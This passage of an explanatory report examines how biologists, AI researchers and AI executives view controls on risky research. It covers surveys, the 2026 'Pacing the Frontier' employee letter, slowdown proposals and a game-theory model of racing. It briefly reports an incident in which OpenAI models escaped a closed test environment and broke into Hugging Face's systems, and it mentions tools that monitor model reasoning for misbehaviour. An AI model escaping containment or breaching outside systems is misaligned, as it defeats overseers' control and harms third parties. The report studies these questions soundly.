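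Engel-Glatter and Ienca (2018) found similar views when they interviewed scientists in Switzerland for *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research of concern*. All of the scientists knew of the debate about dual-use research, but few had reflected on how it applied to their own work. All believed in freedom of research, but a majority supported some form of regulation.

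Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, measured the gap more directly by surveying biologists at a leading American research university in January and February 2022. Of 347 people contacted, 183 responded (53%). The researchers excluded 56 who finished too quickly or failed attention checks, leaving 127. Only 27 were faculty members, the group that includes heads of laboratories, and most of the others were postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. Almost all worked at the lower biosafety levels, and most thought their laboratory could do little or no harm.

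The study held people to a standard that they set themselves. It randomly assigned participants to four groups, three of which answered the same questions about different risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of materials, or the release of information that others could misuse. These participants said how often a typical scientist in their research community should consider the risk, and how often they considered it in their own laboratory. They failed to meet the expectation if they considered the risk less often than they said a typical scientist should.

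| Risk | Felt unofficially responsible for considering it | Had received training on it | Faculty who met their own expectation | Others who met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 71% | 70% | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 82% | 13% | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Release of information | 93% | 7% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

Across the three risks, 8 of 19 faculty members met their own expectation, compared with 9 of the 65 other participants. Non-faculty participants most often said they had never or almost never considered misuse or information release in their own laboratory. Participants felt most responsible for the risks on which they had the least training. For all three risks, participants most often said that the subject never or almost never came up in laboratory meetings.

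A low number does not always mean negligence. Someone who works with harmless yeast may sensibly think about bioterrorism less often than a typical colleague should, and asking what colleagues "should" do invites high-minded answers. The faculty figures come from six or seven people per risk, so one different reply would change a share by about 15 percentage points. Greene and colleagues also warn against applying the findings to laboratories outside universities. But they argue that the people who did not reply were probably less interested in these risks than those who did, in which case the true gap would be larger.

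Participants gave reasons for the shortfall. Only seven thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider these risks, and most thought that they discouraged it. They rated the burden of dealing with accidents and misuse as light to moderate. For dangerous information, the burden rose from an average of 2.4 out of 5 at the design stage to 3.3 during writing and publication. By then a scientist has spent years on the result and needs the paper, which is a reason to ask about risks early. Greene and colleagues recommend a short checklist that would clear most projects quickly. One participant feared that the open spirit of science could be "lost in mazes of senseless bureaucracy", and a two-page form would provoke less of that fear than a committee.

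### The staff who apply the rules

Biosafety officers see how rules work across many laboratories and have no experiments of their own to defend. For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) sent a survey in March and April 2024 to 1,096 people drawn from a professional association and official contacts for institutional biosafety committees. They received 541 full or partial responses (49%) and analysed the 520 from the United States. At the time, American institutions worked under a 2014 policy on dual-use research of concern and a 2017 framework for pathogens that researchers had made more likely to cause a pandemic.

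The respondents were lukewarm about both. On a scale where 5 meant extremely effective, they gave the dual-use policy 2.80 for reducing risk and the framework 2.65. But they did not report much harm to science. They rated the effect of the dual-use policy on research at 3.00 in universities, the midpoint between extremely negative and extremely positive, and at 3.57 in government bodies. Laboratory heads might have answered less favourably, since they would have filled in the forms and borne the delays. Still, the ratings from people who administer oversight are some evidence against predictions that it seriously damages research.

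Money was a more common complaint. University respondents rated financial support at 2.13 out of 5 for the dual-use policy, 1.83 for the framework on enhanced pathogens, and 2.87 for the select agent programme, which has the force of law. Gillum and colleagues suggest that biosafety officers may therefore give less attention to the policies without statutory backing. Staffing also made a difference. Only 20% of biosafety officers who worked alone said their institution reviewed experiments beyond those the dual-use policy covered, compared with 56% in teams of five or more.

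This voluntary review was less common at companies, where 27% of respondents (12 of 44) reported it, compared with 46% at public institutions and 52% at private non-profit ones. Commercial organisations also rated their channels for reporting rule-breaking lower than government bodies did (3.35 against 4.05). Companies conducted less research that fell under the policy, which may explain why some saw no need for extra review. Even so, the figures cast doubt on the assumption that firms will voluntarily extend oversight to research that federal rules don't cover.

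### Reactions to the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

The executive order of May 2025 turned many of these general questions into decisions about particular grants, because agencies had to pause or review projects that might fall under its definition. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language news article, reports that 40 projects were still on hold when the new rules appeared in July 2026. About half of them concerned tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some halted antibody studies had no direct connection with a pathogen.

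A definition based on outcomes can cover work that few people had in mind, such as some tuberculosis research. Resistance to treatment is one of the seven listed outcomes, and a laboratory may need resistant bacteria to learn why a drug fails. Such a project should fall outside the ban unless it could also seriously damage society, but the investigator applying for the grant has to judge that first.

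Scientists who disagree about gain-of-function research criticized the same wording. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for stricter control of risky pathogen research, but according to Huxiu he thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Her claim about motive is hard to test, but a sharp fall in applications to study transmission while funding remained available would be one sign of a chilling effect.

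The policy also has supporters among scientists. Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban on creating mirror organisms. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and natural defences might fail to stop them. Other scientists think it is too early for such a ban. Wain-Hobson also approves of case-by-case review for doubtful projects, since no list can anticipate everything biologists will try. He calls the section on responsibilities "radical" because it puts so much of the burden on the principal investigator.

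In 2007, 87% of American life scientists surveyed agreed that the investigator should make the first evaluation. Investigators now have that duty, and could lose federal funding for five years if they fail in it. They must judge whether a project carries a substantial risk of one of the listed outcomes. Sutton's respondents already feared accidental violations, even under rules that named the agents. Cautious investigators may declare more projects than necessary or drop the topic, as some laboratories did with their microbe collections.

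Other parts of the policy address weaknesses that the surveys had found. According to Mondaq, institutions must evaluate all their proposed and current life-science research, including work that nobody had thought risky, and must train researchers every year. Greene and colleagues had found that hardly any participants had training on misuse or dangerous information. How thorough the new training is will depend partly on money, and biosafety officers had already rated the support for earlier policies as poor. Agencies had up to 120 days to issue detailed guidance, so the first reactions came from people who did not yet know how their funder would apply the rules.

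These reactions come from specialists who speak publicly, so they don't show what laboratory heads as a group think. Biologists have sometimes asked for restraint themselves, as in the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s, but this policy came from the White House, and some scientists may be judging its source as well as its content.

Privately funded laboratories may be reachable without new legislation. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that American governments have traditionally been reluctant to legislate on scientific research, but suggests that the existing select agent statute might be enough if officials added enhanced pathogens to the list by describing their properties, such as how easily they spread and how severe a disease they cause. Sutton's biodefence researchers overwhelmingly accepted regulation of listed agents, but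 they were thinking of a list of names. Under a list of properties, a company's R&D manager would have to work out whether a virus that does not yet exist would meet the description.

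## What do researchers and staff at AI companies say about controls on their work?

Most surveys of AI researchers, like those of biologists, were aimed at people who publish papers. They include few company staff and almost none of the managers who decide what a company trains. AI has also changed so fast that answers from 2019 or 2023 concern much weaker systems than today's. The two oldest surveys are therefore best read as a record of past opinion, but they covered particular controls in more detail than the later ones.

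### Two surveys from before today's systems

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They contacted 3,030 people, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities.

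Most respondents (68%) wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. A similar survey in 2016 found that 47% did, but the researchers changed their definition of AI safety between the surveys, which may explain part of the rise. 59% agreed that research institutions, including firms, should discuss the ethical implications of potentially harmful work before publishing it, though only 20% agreed strongly.

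The same people also valued openness. When asked what researchers must share every time, 84% named a general description of their methods, but only 22% named the trained model. Researchers were therefore most willing to hold back the part most open to misuse, because an outsider could use the model immediately. Safety may not have been their reason, since a trained model is also expensive to make and valuable to competitors.

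Respondents had firmer views about weapons. Some 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation began working on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a computer-vision project for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Staff can therefore sometimes act as a control. But the 31% were predicting their own behaviour, and they were objecting to a use of AI that few of them worked on, which is easier than giving up their own line of research.

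In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts on the subject about 50 proposed practices. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that equals or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers invited 92 experts in April and May 2023, and 51 replied, 25 of them from "AGI labs", meaning companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

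Respondents rated each practice from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with 0 for neither, so an average of 1 means the typical answer was "somewhat agree". The table gives averages for some of the practices.

| What AI labs should do | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a powerful model | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Commission outside audits of models before release | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
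| Publish results of internal risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine models before release | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notify a state body before release | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

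Lab staff backed audits and risk assessments as strongly as outsiders did. They supported pausing less strongly, though their average of 1.36 is still well above "somewhat agree". Two of the 51 respondents disagreed with pausing, and judging by the averages, both almost certainly worked at labs. Without them, the lab average would be about 1.6. Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any single practice, so the gap could be due to chance.

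There is some sign that the gap is part of a pattern, which would make it matter more. Lab staff were also less keen than outsiders on registering training runs or notifying a government, and keener on publishing their own assessments and letting rival labs examine their models. Like the American biologists of 2007, they seemed to prefer controls that leave the decision with people in the field. But patterns are easy to find among 50 statements once the results are known, and lab staff's support for outside audits does not fit this one neatly.

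Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff agreed more than academics or civil society across all 50 practices combined, a statistically significant difference. They suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. However, their test pooled every rating, so one person's enthusiasm could count up to 50 times. Lab staff may also have been approving what their employers already did. OpenAI, for example, had already commissioned outside tests of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

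The abstract wording probably raised agreement, as Schuett's team acknowledges. The statement on pausing, for example, applies once "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities are detected, and each respondent could decide what was sufficient. The choice of respondents also mattered. Among machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019, 59% supported discussing possible harms before publication, whereas 98% of Schuett's respondents thought labs should review research internally for possible harms. The questions differed a little, but Schuett's team had chosen people for their expertise in safety and governance, and such people are likely to favour governance.

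### What company researchers told interviewers in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and were mainly about AI that does AI research. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, most of them doctoral students, and the other five came from nonprofits, large technology firms and a start-up.

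All eleven current and former company staff were research scientists, not managers. The study therefore cannot show whether the people who set their budgets share their views on controls.

Twenty of the 25 interview participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify other dangers because faster research would speed up the development of every capability, including harmful ones. In 17, they feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI progress would become explosive.

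Company researchers said they regularly discussed the subject at work, and one said that leaders raised it themselves. An academic said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised it as a crank. Company staff may be better informed, since they see new models first. But people who expect explosive progress are more likely to join such companies, and sceptical participants pointed out that the companies gain from impressing investors.

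Participants were split on whether governments or developers should set red lines for automated research, and even supporters saw difficulties. They raised three main objections:

- **Specification.** A rule needs a measurable threshold, such as a score on a test. The more exact the threshold, the less closely it tracks the danger, because a model could reach the score and be harmless, or miss it and still be dangerous.
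- **Verification and enforcement.** Ordinary software tools already help improve AI systems, so it is hard to say when self-improvement begins. One company researcher called checking compliance "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance.
- **Timing and competition.** A red line set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless. A researcher at a frontier company thought that any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

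A former company researcher partly defended red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule stops some harmless work, but a company cannot easily argue its way around it.

Field and colleagues say that almost all participants favoured transparency measures. Five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds, often without being asked directly. Proposals included compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and more information for outsiders about the models it uses internally. Such measures address the objection about timing fairly well, because governments could watch developments before deciding on a limit.

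Disclosure does less to answer the objection about enforcement. Officials can't tell whether a company's report is complete without some of the access they would need to check compliance with a red line. A report also doesn't stop any work by itself. If it showed a company approaching a dangerous level, somebody would still have to decide what level was too high, and by then the company would have more invested in continuing. Researchers who fear needless restrictions may favor disclosure partly because it doesn't stop work by itself.

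Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. Participants mentioned the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power as reasons for keeping models internal. If those who expect this are right, a rule that requires tests before release would miss the most worrying systems. Schuett's respondents had earlier given only lukewarm support, an average score of 0.97, to the proposal that labs treat internal deployment much like external deployment.

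The numbers may be unreliable, though the objections themselves do not depend on them. Participants were not a random sample, and ten came through professional contacts or recommendations, although the researchers looked for people who disagreed with one another. One researcher developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify participants' positions for some of the published charts.

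### What the wider field worries about

A much larger survey gives a different impression of researchers' priorities. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (March 2026), analyses 4,260 responses from people who had written AI papers. The survey ran in June and July 2024. The team e-mailed 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%. Most respondents (77%) worked at universities or research organisations.

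They were optimistic on the whole, with 87% believing that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. An open question asked what one thing worried them most. The table gives the five most common answers and three that came up less often:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
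| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3.4% figure as evidence that extinction and other distant dangers receive too much attention. They are right that the field as a whole is not preoccupied with catastrophe. But respondents could name only one main worry, so a researcher who feared catastrophe but feared fraud slightly more would count only under fraud. If the team had asked people to rate each risk, far more than 3.4% might have expressed concern about extinction.

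Twenty of 25 interviewees named automated research as a leading danger, but the two results are compatible. Field and colleagues sought out people who had worked on self-improving AI or thought about it, and asked them directly about that risk. Their interviews also took place a year later, when AI systems could do more of the research work.

Most of O'Donovan's respondents agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. They wanted governments to increase funding for AI in healthcare and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. A safety framework that tests whether a model would help a criminal addresses their most common worry, malicious use, but does little about misinformation, lost jobs or hype, which worry researchers now and depend on how companies sell their products.

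Answers to two questions close to regulation favoured limits on companies. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% supported requiring the original creator's explicit permission, as did 43% of industry researchers, so working for a company seems to have made little difference here. But industry researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI.

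Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source, which would put the models beyond their developers' control. But in 2023, 84% of Schuett's experts had agreed that labs should not open-source powerful models unless they could show that doing so was sufficiently safe. O'Donovan's team did not define "open source", and someone who trusts that most models are safe could consistently hold both views. Still, many AI researchers probably see open release as a defence against corporate power, and would resist a control that safety specialists take for granted.

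### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the U.S. government to support international work on the technical and political tools for regulating the speed of this research. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. By the next day it had more than 1,200.

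The signatories included people who lead some of the research that the letter describes. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among them Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Nolan connects the letter with an incident earlier that month, when OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

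akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Almost a quarter of the total, 267 people, signed anonymously, although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Some may simply have wanted privacy, while others may have feared consequences at work. A number of the named signatories had no part in research, among them a recruiter and an account executive.

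The signatories were a small share of staff. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These figures are minimum levels of support on one evening, because employees who didn't sign may have opposed the letter, missed it or preferred not to sign.

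The letter does not call for a pause, and most signatories do not seem to have wanted one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an outsider who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the letter does not call for a stop. But nobody polled the signatories, and Wildeford's account depends on which of them he spoke to.

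Competition is one reason for their caution. They say in the statement that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement in the industry that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. If one company stopped and its rivals did not, the danger would remain and a less careful company might take the lead. An effective slowdown would also need a way to check that everyone was keeping to it, and the signatories say the tools for this do not yet exist.

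Many signatories also value what fast progress could bring. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping, spoke of eliminating death and disease, and promised to resist a permanent pause. thezvi argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and object only to a sudden acceleration far beyond that. On this reading, pacing would limit only that acceleration, while a pause would stop work they consider beneficial.

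Others would go further. Another OpenAI employee wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, because none will stop on its own. A colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models thought that governments might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. They could all sign the same text because it committed them only to preparation.

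This breadth makes the letter weaker evidence of support for any particular control. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained about the phrase "address emerging risks". A reader might take it to mean ordinary security failures, while a signatory might mean human extinction. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but considers it a reasonable compromise to get so many signatures.

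Signing also required little of most people, at least once their employers had approved, because nobody had to delay a project or accept an inspector. The letter shows that a substantial number of staff endorse building the means to slow the whole industry, but not whether they would accept a particular slowdown of their own work.

### Staff who spoke anonymously

In November 2026, Axios drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff who considered unreleased models unsafe to release, and some who wanted training to stop. These views are stronger than those in the July letter, whose signatories asked for no change in the current pace.

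Anonymous interviews are useful because outsiders cannot examine a model that a company has not released. The company's staff may be the only available witnesses, and some would not speak under their own names. If several employees describe the same failed test, a reporter can compare their accounts and ask for documents. Their fears about what a model might do are harder to check, even if they agree, because colleagues may share a mistaken impression.

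The sources show that some insiders hold these views, but not how common the views are. Two dozen people are about 0.1% of the roughly 26,000 employees in the LinkedIn estimate. Reporters look for people with something to disclose, and contented employees have little reason to call them. A source may also be repeating what colleagues believe, or trying to win an internal argument about a release date.

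Readers also can't tell from the number of sources how many of them decide what a company trains. Statements from two dozen safety researchers would be very different evidence from the same statements by two dozen heads of research. An anonymous account can therefore support a claim that managers and staff disagree only if the reporter indicates the rank of the people on each side.

### Do senior people support controls more?

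None of the surveys can be used to compare managers with the people they manage. Schuett and colleagues recorded where respondents worked but not their rank, and O'Donovan and colleagues compared universities, firms and the public sector. Field and colleagues interviewed one person who ran a company, a start-up founder. The founder thought frontier companies could not hold back their best models for long because they must show investors growing revenue.

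The July letter is the closest there is to evidence about R&D managers. Besides the chief scientists, its signatories included OpenAI's chief research officer and one of its research managers, and a vice-president and a director of AI research at Meta. These people allocate staff and computing power to projects. thezvi observes that far more than 4% of the best-known people at the companies signed, which might suggest that support rises with seniority.

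The same post offers another explanation, that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Famous names bring a petition attention, so organisers have good reason to approach them first and more than once. Senior leaders also had a particular reason to like this proposal, since it would bind their competitors too. By contrast, the statement about pausing in the 2023 survey concerned what a lab should do when its own model proved dangerous, and did not require rivals to stop.

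A fair comparison would need the shares of research managers and of other researchers who signed at each company. Many people on the saved list gave only their employer's name, and the most common title at OpenAI and Anthropic, "member of technical staff", does not show whether someone is a manager.

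## When do research leaders ask for controls, and on what conditions?

Research leaders asked for limits on their own fields long before the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter of July 2026. Molecular biologists postponed some of their experiments in 1974, and a group of companies that make DNA to order agreed in 2009 to screen what they sell. All of these requests came with conditions, which show how much control the leaders were prepared to accept.

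### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the altered bacteria might escape and spread.

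In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method and stood to gain a great deal by rushing ahead.

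The request covered only some recombinant DNA experiments, and the deferral would last only until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The signatories also wanted experts to draft any lasting rules, through an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and an international meeting of scientists. As far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to the deferral.

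The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Participants replaced the halt with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, including using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Lawyers warned them that they could be liable for injuries, which gave them a selfish reason to agree. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now thought the restrictions unnecessary.

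NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976, but they bound only the institutions it funded. Drug companies broadly accepted the safety standards but objected to particular terms. The guidelines limited most cultures to ten litres, far too little for manufacturing, and companies feared that registering their projects would reveal trade secrets. Meanwhile, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT and then passed its own ordinance. Companies that might face different rules in every town had reason to prefer a single national standard.

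Congress considered bills to extend the guidelines to industry but passed none, partly because university scientists, who had become less worried about the hazards, lobbied against them. NIH later set up a voluntary scheme that protected confidential information. Companies such as Eli Lilly, which wanted to produce insulin in large vats, submitted their plans for review once NIH had dealt with the terms that would have harmed them most.

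Details of the rules also favoured some competitors over others. In 1978 the start-up Genentech made human insulin in bacteria using chemically synthesised genes, which largely escaped the restrictions on human DNA. A competing Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England.

The people who asked for the halt were principal investigators, not R&D managers. They competed for discoveries, and a seven-month delay cost them no revenue. Berg doubted that companies would do the same. Looking back in *Nature* in 2008, he argued that publicly funded scientists should act early, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate a field.

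### Companies that make DNA to order

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from a sequence that a customer sends them, so someone who could not obtain a dangerous virus might try to order its genes. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, compare orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. No law required this when they began. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

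Screening costs money because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones, so a trained person has to look at each doubtful match. A competitor that skips screening can deliver sooner and charge less. Representatives of companies that screen have therefore spoken in favour of rules, on the condition that they bind every provider so that rivals carry the same cost.

The American government tried to meet this condition with a 2024 framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen, but the executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it. Such a rule brings more business to companies that screen, though a provider with enough private or foreign customers could ignore it.

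A company can also ask for a mandatory standard that it already meets, so that only its rivals pay more. Existing screening may not be a good enough standard. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 DNA synthesis providers had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A law that only made common practice compulsory would help the companies that asked for it more than it would hinder a determined terrorist. The companies' self-interest would do no harm if the law raised the standard for everyone.

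### What AI executives asked for in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at first preferred disclosure to stricter rules. He explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that laws written while the dangers were still vague might impose pointless duties and miss the real risks. He changed his position after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed how much harm AI could do in cyberattacks. He now wanted outside parties to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. He also wanted the government to be able to block a release, but only over risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research.

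In September, Amodei also asked for AI to improve more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he named two things that had convinced him: AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

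Amodei's plan has three steps. First, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Until they succeeded, Amodei thought, American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

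Other executives agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through". Such general endorsements commit a company to very little. Berkowitz also suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, since Senator Bernie Sanders was already demanding a forced pause.

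Altman's stated support was less conditional than Amodei's plan. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he welcomed a federal framework but thought OpenAI could address safety without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition law.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supported voluntary slowdowns until companies had common safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He made a more technical proposal on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a set score until they could better understand and monitor their models.

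Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested, as an example of sufficient progress, a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The limit would therefore be temporary, like the biologists' deferral. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that he did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect, which makes the proposal easier to support.

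Perplexity also has problems as a basis for limits. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, and companies prepare their data differently. Perplexity does not measure improvements made after the first stage of training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress.

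On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which proposes five principles for a law. The most specific would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that regulators could also block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, and that the law would cover only frontier companies.

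His main condition was that the rules should bind everyone. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes his view that the only way to ensure widespread compliance is "to enshrine it in law". Anthropic makes itself wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for this kind of research, a fraction of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait as well.

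Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for shared standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. They complain that they must make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal gives governments no specific role and does not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

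### Why support depends on the rival

A simple example shows why a manager who sincerely wants to go slowly may do so only if competitors do. Two companies each choose whether to develop a dangerous technology slowly or to race. In each cell of the table, the first number is what Company A gets and the second is what Company B gets.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
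| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by going slowly and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A fully believed B's promise to go slowly, A would still race, because it would get 4 instead of 3.

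Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. If its rival goes slowly, a company that races gets 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by going slowly too. If its rival races, it gets 1 − 2 = −1 by racing, less than the 0 it would get by going slowly. Going slowly is now the best choice whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect if the regulator caught every racer. If it caught only some, a penalty of 2 would work only when the chance of being caught was above one half.

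The result changes if a company that races alone gains only 2 instead of 4, with no penalty. If B races, A still does better by racing (1 instead of 0), but if B goes slowly, A does better by going slowly too (3 instead of 2). A's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to go slowly. If that probability is *p*, A gets 3*p* on average by going slowly and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* by racing. Going slowly is better when *p* is above one half, so good proof that B is going slowly can be enough for A to do the same.

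OpenAI's complaint about not knowing what other laboratories do fits this last case, where information solves the problem. Amodei's demand for a law fits the first case, where companies need a penalty as well. The disagreement depends on how much a company would gain by racing while the others held back. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If models can help build their successors, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, which would make racing alone more tempting and strengthen the argument for penalties.

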